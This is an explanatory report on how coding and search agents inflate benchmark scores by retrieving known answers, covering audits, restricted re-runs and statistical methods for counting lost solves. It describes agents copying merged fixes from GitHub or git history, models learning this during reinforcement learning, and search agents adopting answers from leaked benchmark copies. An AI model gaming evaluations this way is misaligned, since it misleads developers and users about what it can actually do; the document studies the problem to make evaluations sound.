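- the result of every task in both runs, so that others can count the lost and gained solves.

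## Coding agents run with and without access to the fix

For its 2026 study, Cursor audited transcripts from SWE-Bench Pro, then did restricted re-runs on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Jain was looking for what he calls "reward hacking", the usual name for scoring well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure.

### The audit of Opus 4.8

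The auditor, also an AI agent, read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at "max", the highest effort setting, and judged whether Claude had retrieved the known answer. It saw the task description and everything Claude did, but not whether the attempt passed. The public set of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety, so the auditor probably read one attempt at each.

In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired source file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. On a task from the database Apache Druid, for example, the agent requested a list of the files changed in the merged pull request from GitHub, and the response also included the changes. In 9% of the transcripts, the agent searched the git history inside the container for the later commit that fixed the bug and took the fix from there. Cursor's own model,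 Composer 2.5, once found this commit, read it, and applied it to the code with a single git command.

Agents can also pick up hints that an answer exists. One Multilingual task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for handling data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Sealing the history and the network would not remove such a clue, but it would make it harder for the agent to act on it.

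Jain's most quoted figure, 63%, is the share of Opus 4.8's successful attempts in which it retrieved the fix. The 57% for web lookups and the 9% for history searches are shares of all attempts, including failures. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the model's open score of 87.1%, about 637 of them passed, and about 401 of those used a retrieved fix. About 417 attempts involved web lookups and about 66 involved history searches. Some attempts may have involved both, so between 417 and 483 attempts retrieved a fix, assuming that other methods were rare.

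So between 16 and 82 attempts retrieved the fix and still failed. The pass rate with retrieval could be as high as 96%, against 75% for the other attempts, or as low as 83%, against 95%. The published percentages therefore don't show whether attempts with retrieval passed more often than the rest, or whether retrieval would be the cause if they did.

### The scores without access

Cursor then repeated the runs in its strict harness, which hides the project's history and blocks the network except for package registries. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at max effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a net loss of about 103 tasks. Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a net loss of about 151 tasks. Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, lost less than one point.

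Cursor published fuller results for SWE-bench Multilingual, covering 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Jain lists them by open score. The table shows 11 of the 18, with each one's rank when all 18 are sorted by restricted score.

| Model (effort) | Open score | Restricted score | Point drop | Open rank | Restricted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |
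| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 | 8 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 (medium) | 77.33% | 75.72% | 1.6 | 12 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 | 15 | 8 |
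| Opus 4.6 (high) | 76.11% | 75.22% | 0.9 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30% | 74.20% | 1.1 | 18 | 15 |

Composer 2.5 falls from ninth to last, and Opus 4.6 at max effort climbs from 15th to eighth, though its score barely changes. The same seven configurations lead both lists, with only the fourth and fifth swapping places.

The large changes in rank occur where scores are close together. In the restricted list, less than two points separate eighth place from 15th, so a few tasks either way would reorder most of those places. It is fairly safe to say that Composer 2.5 dropped from the middle of the table to somewhere near the bottom, but it is last by only one point, which is weak evidence that it is worse than all 17 others.

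The differences between successive models are more informative than the ranks. With open access, Opus 4.8 at max effort beats Opus 4.6 at max effort by 14.8 points. Without access, it beats it by 6.0. The step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.6. This supports the title of Jain's article, which says that reward hacking is "swamping" gains in intelligence: on this benchmark, more than half of the apparent progress over two model versions disappears with the network and the history. (Six points of progress do remain.)

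Similarly, raising Opus 4.8's effort from "high" to "max" adds 8.1 points in the open runs and 2.8 in the restricted ones. A developer who looked only at the open scores would greatly overestimate how much the extra reasoning helps. But the drop from open to restricted scores doesn't rise steadily with effort. Opus 4.8 loses more at low effort than at medium or high, and Opus 4.7 loses more at xhigh than at max.

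### Chance, and what else the strict harness removed

Jain reports no repeated runs or error margins. The open score of 91.16% can't come from a single run of 300 tasks, since solving 273 would give 91.00% and solving 274 would give 91.33%. Cursor may have averaged several attempts or left some tasks out, and either would affect how much the scores vary by chance.

To estimate roughly how much chance affects the scores, suppose that each score comes from one attempt per task and that 10% of tasks change outcome between two unchanged runs. On 300 tasks, chance alone would then often move the score by two points and occasionally by more than three and a half. Most of the drops in the table are about that size or smaller. The drops of 7.5 and 9.1 points are clearly larger, and so are the two big ones on SWE-Bench Pro, where chance matters less because there are more tasks. All 18 configurations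 scored lower in the restricted runs, which would be very unlikely if the small drops were due only to chance.

Cursor removed the history and the network together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. For Opus 4.8, the audit suggests that the web mattered more, since the agent used it about six times as often as the history. But an agent that loses the web may turn to the history instead, so blocking the web alone might have lowered its score less than the audit implies. Jain gives no audit percentages for Composer 2.5, so its 20.7-point drop could come mostly from either source.

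Cursor's copies of the SWE-bench containers also dated from before the maintainers removed later commits. Repeating the Multilingual runs with current containers should produce smaller drops for any model that relied on those commits. It's less clear that this applies to SWE-Bench Pro, a separate project in which Adams and colleagues still found the leak in May 2026.

The strict harness blocks documentation and forums along with the fixes, so some of each drop could come from losing ordinary reference material. Opus 4.6 faced the same blocks on the same tasks and lost less than a point on both benchmarks, so these tasks can't depend much on outside documentation, at least for that model. The newer models might use documentation more, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 14 or 20 points.

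### Do newer models copy more?

Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. He notes that the GPT models don't show the same escalation. At the same effort settings, GPT-5.5 loses slightly less than GPT-5.4. So the evidence for the trend comes mainly from three versions of Claude Opus, which at max effort lose 0.3, 4.3 and 9.1 points on Multilingual.

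The conclusion also assumes that a larger drop in score means a model copied more often, but Jain gives audit results only for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which could mean that it rarely retrieved fixes, or that it often retrieved them but could have solved those tasks anyway.

Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. In that audit, Opus 4.6 copied the fix from the history in 25% of its passes and Opus 4.7 did so in 18%, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). The older model's share is higher than the newer one's, and it is large for a model whose score hardly changed in Cursor's restricted re-run. Datacurve and Cursor ran the models in different set-ups, so Opus 4.6 may have behaved differently in Cursor's harness. An audit of Cursor's own Opus 4.6 transcripts would answer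 the question. Until then, the re-runs support a narrower claim, that the newer Claude models' scores depended more on access to the fix.

### Tests that only the published fix can pass

An agent can also fail a task in the restricted run for reasons that have little to do with its ability to fix the bug. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. In some of them, the hidden tests require details that the task description never mentions. VentureBeat describes a case where an agent wrote a valid solution but failed because the tests tried to import a symbol that existed only in the original author's version. An agent that had opened the merged fix would have seen the name and used it.

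If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in Cursor's run with access to the fix, so at least 17 of those points would have come from broken tasks. Not all of these points required the published fix, because some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. In the restricted run, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, so the minimum from broken tasks is only 3 points. The whole 14-point drop could therefore have come from broken tasks, provided that Opus 4.8 passed as many sound tasks without access as with it. For example, sound tasks might contribute 60 points to both scores, and broken tasks 27.1 points with access and 13.0 without. The published scores aren't enough to determine how much of the drop came from broken tasks. Comparing the two runs only on tasks that reviewers have judged sound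 would show how much of the drop remains without them.

### Prompts, published scores and Cursor's interests

The drops Cursor measured depend on its prompts and harness, and a different prompt would probably have produced different drops. LLM Stats lists Anthropic's self-reported score for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro as 69.2%, lower than the 73.0% Cursor measured with access removed, so the two companies' runs must also differ in other ways. Subtracting Cursor's 14.1-point drop from Anthropic's score would correct for an effect that Anthropic's runs may not have contained.

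Cursor has a stake in these results because it sells Composer 2.5 in competition with the other models it tested, and it benefits from arguments against public benchmarks. Jain says the company prefers benchmarks built from non-public code, such as its own CursorBench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent benchmarks but ahead of both on CursorBench.

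The results are not very flattering to Cursor, though. Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor doesn't treat the model's open score on that benchmark as reliable. Cursor also profits from its rivals' models, and it praised Opus 4.8 for its persistence on harder tasks when it added the model to its product. Cursor's interests probably affect which benchmark it recommends more than they affect the measured drops.

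### A model that gained nothing from access

Access to the history raises a score only if the agent looks for the fix and can use it, and training affects both. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and its developers' software rewards the attempts that pass. If the containers still hold the fix, reading it is an easy way to earn the reward. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes this happening in SWE-bench containers whose later commits had not been properly deleted. Poolside's model learned to do the same in training, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models.

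Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained a model under the opposite condition, blocking two git commands throughout training, one that lists past commits and one that displays a commit's contents. An agent that tried either received a warning to use something else. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it first on about 60,000 examples of other models' work and then with reinforcement learning. They then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified with the commands blocked and with them available.

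The model scored slightly lower with access to the fix. After the first stage of training, it passed 57.8% of the tasks with the commands blocked and 57.0% with them available. After reinforcement learning, it passed 61.4% with them blocked and 58.4% with them available. When the commands were available, Song and colleagues identified attempts to find the fix in 51 runs of the model from the first stage and 28 runs of the model after reinforcement learning. Those runs passed 56.8% and 57.1% of the time, about the same as the rest.

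Song and colleagues suggest that the model scored lower because it had never been able to use these commands in training, so it used them badly and its searches worked less well than ordinary debugging. That may explain some of the difference after reinforcement learning, but not all of it. On 500 tasks, a fall of three points is 15 tasks. Of the 28 runs that searched for the fix, about 16 passed and 12 failed. Even if all 12 would have passed with the commands blocked, the other three lost tasks would have to come from runs that didn't search for the fix.

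Chance is the more likely explanation for much of the difference. The model's results vary a lot between attempts. It passes 61.4% of the tasks in one attempt, but passes 76.2% at least once in eight attempts. A difference of 15 tasks between two single runs isn't surprising, and the four-task difference after the first stage means very little.

The experiment is also a much weaker test of access than Cursor's. Song and colleagues kept the network on so that agents could install packages, so an agent could in principle have downloaded the fix under either condition. If their containers no longer held the later commits, the two git commands would not have revealed anything useful. The result does show that a model can try to use these commands to find the fix in 5 to 10% of its runs and get no measurable benefit.

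## Deciding which lost solves depended on retrieval

A drop in the pass rate doesn't show which tasks the agent lost. Suppose again that an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in the open run and 70 in the restricted one. It may have lost 10 solves and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 15. The drop is 10 points either way, but in the second case the restriction may have had no effect.

### Counting losses and gains

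To tell these cases apart, the evaluator matches the two runs task by task and sorts the tasks into four groups.

| | Passed in restricted re-run | Failed in restricted re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in open run | a (retained solves) | b (lost solves) |
| Failed in open run | c (gained solves) | d (failed both times) |

With n tasks in total, the net drop is (b − c)/n. The flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two runs, is (b + c)/n. The hypothetical agent's net drop is 10% in both cases, but its flip rate is 10% in one and 40% in the other.

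McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only b and c. If access made no difference, a task that changed outcome would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the number of losses should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Ten tosses all land the same way about 0.2% of the time, so 10 losses and no gains is strong evidence of a real difference. Forty tosses split 25 to 15 or more unevenly about 15% of the time, so 25 losses and 15 gains is weak evidence, even though the net drop is 10 tasks in both cases.

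At the usual 5% threshold, the test needs at least six changed tasks to detect a difference, and six are enough only if they all change in the same direction. Liu and Han calculated how often the test would detect differences on their two sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks, assuming that about 14% of outcomes differ between two runs. It would detect a 13-point difference about half the time on the 45 hardest tasks, and a 5-point difference about four times in five on the other 447.

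The counts from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revision of SWE-Bench Pro by Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), are among the largest published. Dan and colleagues report that after Zheng's team blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. If access to the leaks made no difference, the 201 changed outcomes would split roughly in half, and even a split of 115 to 86 would be unusual. The actual split is about 12 standard deviations from even, so chance can't explain the drop as a whole.

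A summary written for users of OpenAI's Codex, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, identifies the model as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the task set as the 731 public tasks. It gives a score of 78.80% before the restriction and 57.32% after, a drop of 21.48 points. These scores don't match the counts of 186 losses and 15 gains. On 731 tasks, the scores correspond to 576 and 419 passes, a net loss of 157, while the counts give a net loss of 171, or 23.4 points. Leaving some tasks out of the total would widen the gap, because 171 would be a larger share. The counts and scores may come from different runs, but the discrepancy is unresolved. With either set of figures, the drop is far too large to be noise.

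Zheng's team removed several sources of the answer at once. According to the Codex summary, the team replaced each project's history with a single commit, hid files containing answers or tests, removed revealing details from the task data, and blocked code-hosting sites. Before these changes, GLM-5.2 had opened local answer files in 103 tasks and obtained answers from the network in 49. Even if these groups don't overlap, they total 152 tasks, fewer than the 186 it lost, so at least 34 of the losses need another explanation, such as fixes found in the git history, or chance.

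### How many outcomes change when nothing else does

To estimate how many solves would be lost by chance, an evaluator can run the open condition twice without changing anything. Liu and Han repeated their offline runs in this way and found a median loss rate of 13% on the 45 hardest tasks. On the larger set, the rate was 6 to 8% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The rate also depends on the model. When Liu and Han repeated a run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the larger set, about 58 outcomes (13%) flipped. The number of passes fell only from 318 to 313 because the losses and gains nearly cancelled.

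In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time, didn't remove the variation. In two temperature-zero runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then worded its next thought slightly differently. One run searched a single file, later inserted code in the wrong place, and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and passed. If the failed run had been a restricted re-run and the passing run an open one, the task would have counted as a lost solve.

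The flip rate also gives a rough error margin for the drop. If flips are equally likely in either direction, the standard deviation of the net change is about √(flip rate / number of tasks). With a flip rate of 13%, that is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.3 points on 731. Even on 731 tasks, chance could easily account for a drop of one or two points.

These published rates are only a rough guide, because Liu and Han's agents were offline, and an agent with internet access may flip between pass and fail more or less often. Finding the fix online makes a pass nearly certain, which reduces flips, but an agent that searches in one run may not search in the next, which can increase them.

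### Why a re-run of past successes needs a control

An evaluator who mainly wants to know about retrieved solutions may re-run only the tasks that the agent passed. This saves money, but some lost solves will then appear by chance. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It passes about 50, and about 25 of those fail when re-run, even if nothing has changed. The other 50 tasks would have produced about 25 gains if the evaluator had re-run them too.

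This effect was large for an early coding agent. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six unchanged runs of its harness with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks. The agent passed 17.94% of the tasks in one attempt on average, and 23.89% in at least one of two attempts. Two attempts at 100 tasks would therefore produce about 35.9 passes on only 23.9 different tasks, so about 12 tasks would pass both times. About 6 of the 17.9 tasks passed in the first attempt, or 33%, would then fail in the second. Someone who re-ran only the successes offline, with no control, could have attributed a third of them to retrieval even though the agent had retrieved nothing.

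When two runs have the same pass rate, the share of the first run's successes that fail in the second run equals the flip rate divided by twice the pass rate. The table applies this formula to the three agents.

| Agent and tasks | Pass rate | Flip rate | Successes lost in an unchanged re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 18% | 12% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in mini-SWE-agent, larger set from SWE-bench Verified | 71% | 13% | about 9% |
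| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, same set | 81–84% | 6–8% | about 4–5% |

SWE-agent and Qwen have similar flip rates, but SWE-agent loses a much larger share of its successes because it started with so few. A correction based on one agent's losses could therefore be badly wrong for another.

The right control is an unchanged re-run of the same successes, with the network and history still open. If 16 of 80 successes fail without access and 6 fail in the unchanged re-run, removing access accounts for about 10 of the 16 failures. The evaluator should do both re-runs at about the same time, in case the provider updates the model in between.

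This gives the number of losses due to access, but to identify the tasks, the evaluator has to repeat each lost task several times in both conditions. Suppose an agent passes all five new open attempts at a task and fails all five new restricted ones. If its true chance of passing were the same in both conditions, the probability of this result would be at most 1 in 1,024. The evaluator has to exclude the original two attempts from this count, because the task was chosen for its open pass and restricted fail. Repeating GLM-5.2's 186 lost tasks in this way would take 1,860 attempts, compared with 7,310 for the full benchmark.

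### Combining the transcripts with the outcomes

The evaluator can then use the open run's transcripts to check whether the losses are concentrated among tasks where the agent fetched the fix. The hypothetical agent that fell from 80 passes to 70 had fetched the fix in 50 of its 80 successes. Its results might look like this:

| Open transcript | Passed in open run | Lost in restricted re-run | Lost in unchanged re-run |
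|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the fix | 50 | 11 | 2 |
| Did not fetch the fix | 30 | 2 | 2 |

The agent also solves 3 of the 20 tasks it had failed before, so its net loss is 10 solves. Losing access to the fix explains about 9 of the 11 losses among solves where the agent had fetched it, and none of the losses among the other solves. If the agent had instead lost 8 of the 30 solves where it hadn't fetched the fix, the restriction would probably have affected something besides retrieval.

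Dan and colleagues counted the lost solves for the frontier model that had copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks and lost the other 114 (32%).

Some of the 114 losses were probably due to chance. If the model lost 4% to 9% of its successes in an unchanged re-run, as the two newer agents in the earlier table did, chance would explain 14 to 32 of the losses. Losing access to GitHub would then account for the other 82 to 100, or 23 to 28% of the copied solves. Blocking GitHub leaves other copies of the code within reach, so the model might have lost more solves in a sealed environment.

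For Cursor's run of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, Jain doesn't give each group's outcomes in the restricted re-run. About 401 of the 637 passes used a retrieved fix, and the net loss of about 103 tasks is about 26% of that number.

This calculation assumes that the audited attempts are the ones behind the open score, and that the whole net loss came from solves with retrieval. The second assumption holds only if losses among the other 236 passes equal gains among the 94 failures. If Opus instead lost 10 of the 236 and gained 20 of the 94, it must have lost 113 of the solves with retrieval, or 28%. If it lost 30 of the 236, perhaps because it needed documentation, and gained 10 of the 94, it must have lost 83, or 21%.

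The 26% and 32% are close, but they measure slightly different things. Dan and colleagues' figure counts every loss among the copied solves, while the Cursor figure subtracts gains on other tasks. The restrictions also differed. In both cases, agents appear to have solved most of the tasks they had solved with a retrieved fix again without it.

### What a retained solve means

A model that copied the fix in the open run and passed again without access didn't need to copy it, at least on the second attempt. The 237 solves that held up were still copied in the original run, so passing again doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the answer the first time.

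The second pass doesn't prove reasoning either, because a model may download a fix in one run and recall it from training in the next. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their protocol.

Weak tests can also make a solve look retained. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because their tests left part of the change unchecked or checked incidental details. In one task, an agent had to build a new cache layer, but the tests covered only its error cases. A reading function that always returned false and a writing function that did nothing would pass. On such a task, an agent could copy working code in the open run, submit something useless in the restricted run, and pass both times.

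The 32% may overstate the share of copied tasks that were beyond the model's ability. Without the fix, the model might have had no chance on 114 of the 351 tasks and been certain to pass the other 237, or it might have had a 68% chance on every task. The expected number of losses is the same in both cases, and only repeated restricted attempts could distinguish them.

### Missing packages and changed behaviour

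A restriction can cause losses even if the agent never needed the fix. The simplest cause is a missing package. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) checked how often this affects grading by running the reference fix and an empty patch on 120 tasks, with the network open, closed, and then open again. With the network closed, 113 tasks worked as intended, meaning the reference fix passed all three runs and the empty patch failed all three.

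Of the other seven tasks, only one clearly failed because of the restriction. It was written in Go, and its reference fix passed whenever the network was open but failed whenever it was closed, because required modules couldn't download. The reference fixes for two other tasks failed even with the network open, and the remaining four tasks, all from one JavaScript project, ran out of memory. An evaluator who had run the tasks only offline might have blamed the closed network for all seven failures.

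Restoring network access is a useful check for agents too. An agent that lost a solve because of the restriction should usually pass the task again once it regains access. However, the study covers only grading, and an agent may also need packages while it works.

Another model's results can provide some evidence about missing resources, as with Opus 4.6 in Cursor's runs. In the Codex summary of Zheng's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 49.98% to 49.11% under the same restriction that lowered GLM-5.2's score by more than 21 points. If the restriction had removed packages that most tasks required, DeepSeek's score should have dropped sharply too. This isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek passed far fewer tasks to begin with, and some of the tasks that GLM lost may have been ones DeepSeek couldn't solve in either condition.

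Losing access can also change how an agent works. It may spend time retrying blocked requests or building substitutes for packages, as some agents did in Dan and colleagues' sealed runs. This is a particular concern for long attempts. When Dan and colleagues compared three open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, in several harnesses, the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median solved run. Many lost solves may therefore be attempts that came close to a time or token limit. If a restricted attempt reached the limit, the evaluator can repeat it with a higher one before concluding that the agent needed the fix.

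The solves in which the agent didn't fetch the fix can serve as a comparison. If the agent loses more of them in the restricted re-run than in the unchanged one, the extra losses probably come from missing resources or changed behaviour. Some of the losses among solves in which it did fetch the fix probably have the same causes. The evaluator can't simply subtract one rate from the other, though, because the two groups may differ in difficulty.

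Changed behaviour can also produce gains. An agent might fail a task by copying code from a later version that doesn't work with the older project, then pass the re-run without access because it writes its own fix. The net drop would then understate how many solves depended on retrieval, because it subtracts tasks where retrieval did harm.

### Tasks with missing requirements

Defective tasks are harder to interpret, and only the published fix can pass some of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. In one of its two separate reviews, investigator agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%). In the other, a panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%).

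One defective task that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified was based on a pull request that fixed three problems in one function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task description covered only one of the problems, but the hidden tests checked all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly and still failed, while an agent that copied the merged pull request would pass. If that agent loses the solve in a restricted re-run, an evaluator can count the solve as dependent on retrieval but shouldn't treat the loss as a failure of reasoning.

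A model that remembers the fix can pass these defective tasks offline. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination. The same defective task may therefore be a lost solve for one model and a retained solve for another, purely because their training data differed.

Dan and colleagues repaired 119 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with unstated test requirements and discarded another 22. These 141 tasks were 19% of the original benchmark. In one repaired task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac, using an application's folder name if no other name was available. Agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No earlier configuration had passed. After the team added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems it checked solved the task.

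The team made these repairs in review rounds after the one in which it closed the network, so some of the 114 copied solves that the model lost may have been on tasks with unstated requirements. Comparing the lost solves with the repaired tasks would show how many.

According to the Codex summary, Zheng's team corrected defects in 102 tasks, 75 of which had tests that accepted only the reference fix's exact implementation. With the leaks still blocked, GLM-5.2's score then rose from 57.32% to 59.51%, a net gain of 16 tasks, or about a tenth of the 157 it had lost. This small recovery suggests that those defects did not cause most of the drop.

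However, Zheng's team began with 119 reported problems and didn't audit every task, whereas Dan and colleagues reviewed the whole benchmark and repaired or discarded 480 tasks. Many defects may therefore have remained in the version that GLM attempted. The 2.2-point rise between two runs could also be partly chance.

The top score on the repaired benchmark suggests that defects may matter more for other models. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 under the locked protocol, while Opus 4.8 solved 73.0% in Cursor's restricted run on the original benchmark. Strong agents can evidently pass nearly all the repaired tasks without looking up the fix, so defects in the original tasks may have caused some of the failures in Cursor's run.

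But the difference between those two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the defects, because Opus 5 is a newer model that attempted a smaller set of tasks under a different grader, and it may have memorised some of the fixes. An evaluator would have to run one model on the original and repaired versions of the same tasks, each with and without access, using the same grader apart from the repairs under study. If removing access lowered the score by 14 points on the original tasks but only 3 on the repaired ones, the defects would account for most of the 14-point drop.

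## Search agents: removing the answer source while keeping search

Sealing the network is a reasonable restriction for a coding agent, because a programmer can fix most bugs offline. A search agent answers questions by querying the web and reading pages, so a sealed run takes away much of the ability the test measures. Suppose a benchmark asks when a small observatory replaced its first telescope, and the answer, 1931, appears in an old annual report. An agent might find the report after several searches, or it might find a copy of the benchmark that lists the question next to "1931". It would probably fail offline in either case, so the failure wouldn't show which page it had used online.

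The evaluator needs a re-run that removes the benchmark copy and leaves the annual report. Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI call the problem search-time contamination, which occurs when an agent retrieves pages that contain clues to the answer because they derive from the test itself. The annual report also contains the answer, but it existed independently of the test, and the agent's task is to find it.

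### Blocking Hugging Face

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. Perplexity lets users block particular sites, restrict a search to listed sites, or filter pages by date, which made several restricted re-runs possible. The researchers also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, the dataset site that hosted the benchmark copies. The rates below therefore apply only to Perplexity's agents.

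The agents attempted three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred fields, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, which each agent attempted four times.

A short program flagged a question if the agent had retrieved any web address containing both "huggingface" and a name for the benchmark, such as "hle". It flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions for each agent, about 1% of SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA attempts. The paper's headline figure of roughly 3% is closest to the HLE result.

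This check misses copies on other sites and copies with unrelated names, and it would wrongly flag a Hugging Face dataset about athletes, because "athlete" contains "hle". It also doesn't show whether the agent saw the row with its own question. HLE and GPQA restrict access to their official copies on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of those users had removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers recognise test data and keep it out of training.

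On HLE, the agents were more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and about 20 for Sonar Deep Research. On GPQA, they were no more accurate on flagged questions, and sometimes less accurate. Flagged and unflagged questions may differ in difficulty, so these comparisons have the same weakness as comparing coding trials that fetched the fix with trials that didn't.

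Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the flagged questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The re-run also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that did not appear in the first comparison, possibly because the agent searched longer on hard questions and so found more copies, which would make the flagged questions harder to begin with.

### What the 15% means for the whole score

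Han and colleagues don't say whether the 15% fall is in percentage points or relative. It is almost certainly in points, because their chart of these results has an axis labelled "Accuracy Difference (%)", which describes one accuracy subtracted from another. If an agent had answered 40% of the flagged questions correctly, a 15-point fall would leave 25%, while a relative fall of 15% would leave 34%.

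For Sonar Pro on HLE, 15 points on 84 flagged questions is about 13 questions, or 0.5 points on the whole benchmark. On SimpleQA, where the program flagged 52 questions for the same agent, a fall of that size would change the score by about 0.2 points. (The 15% is a rough overall figure, and the fall varied between agents and benchmarks.)

Han and colleagues argue that 3% can decide a ranking on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by 2.2 points. But the 3% is the share of questions affected, and the score changes by much less. A correction of 0.5 points would close less than a quarter of o3's lead.

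The 0.5-point figure is uncertain. If 20% of outcomes flip between unchanged runs, the result on 84 questions has a standard deviation of about 5 points from chance alone. The true fall on those questions could plausibly be from 5 to 25 points, or 0.2 to 0.8 points on the whole score.

The result may also be hard to repeat, because Han and colleagues asked for several open copies of HLE to be removed or restricted. If those copies disappear, an agent with the same search tool will find fewer answers in its open run.

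### Separating leaked answers from the value of search

The researchers also ran the full benchmarks under several restrictions. With no search at all, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell sharply. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it, so an evaluator who had only cut the network would have attributed about two thirds of its score to retrieval. Blocking only Hugging Face lowered the scores modestly. GPQA scores barely changed under any of the restrictions, presumably because the models could already answer most of those questions without search.

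The true effect of leaked answers on HLE lies between these two results. Blocking Hugging Face leaves copies available elsewhere, such as example questions in research papers, while turning off search also removes legitimate evidence.

A date filter can narrow the range. Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, which should remove copies of the benchmark on every site. Scores stayed well above those without search. This suggests that most of the benefit of search came from older pages. On HLE and SimpleQA, scores were still lower than with open search, especially for Sonar Deep Research on HLE.

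Some of that remaining drop could come from losing leaked answers, and some from losing useful newer pages. The filter also depends on Perplexity's recorded dates and can make mistakes when a page has none. Even a perfect date filter wouldn't remove an old forum post that a question writer had used as the source of both a question and its answer.

HLE's makers faced the same problem when they chose their questions. Scale AI describes flagging every question that a model, such as one of Perplexity's Sonar models, answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it. People then checked each flagged question by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The hand check mattered because a question that needs several searches and some reasoning would also be flagged.

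### Six medical benchmarks

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* looked for leaked answers on any site, using 6,803 medical and biological questions from six benchmarks. It mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba that records every search and page visit. Exam questions are a demanding case because revision sites and flashcard collections copy them freely. In one example, the agent found its question and the answer on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning, and adopted that answer.

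The study used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge whether retrieved text contained both the exact question and its correct answer. A similar question with a different patient age didn't count, nor did a clinical guideline that would help deduce the answer. When people checked the model's detections on MedQA, a benchmark of US licensing-exam questions, they confirmed about 95%. On part of another benchmark, Medbullets, they confirmed all of the detections and found that the model had caught 83% of the real cases. The 83% figure is based on very few cases, since the model detected only ten such steps in all of Medbullets.

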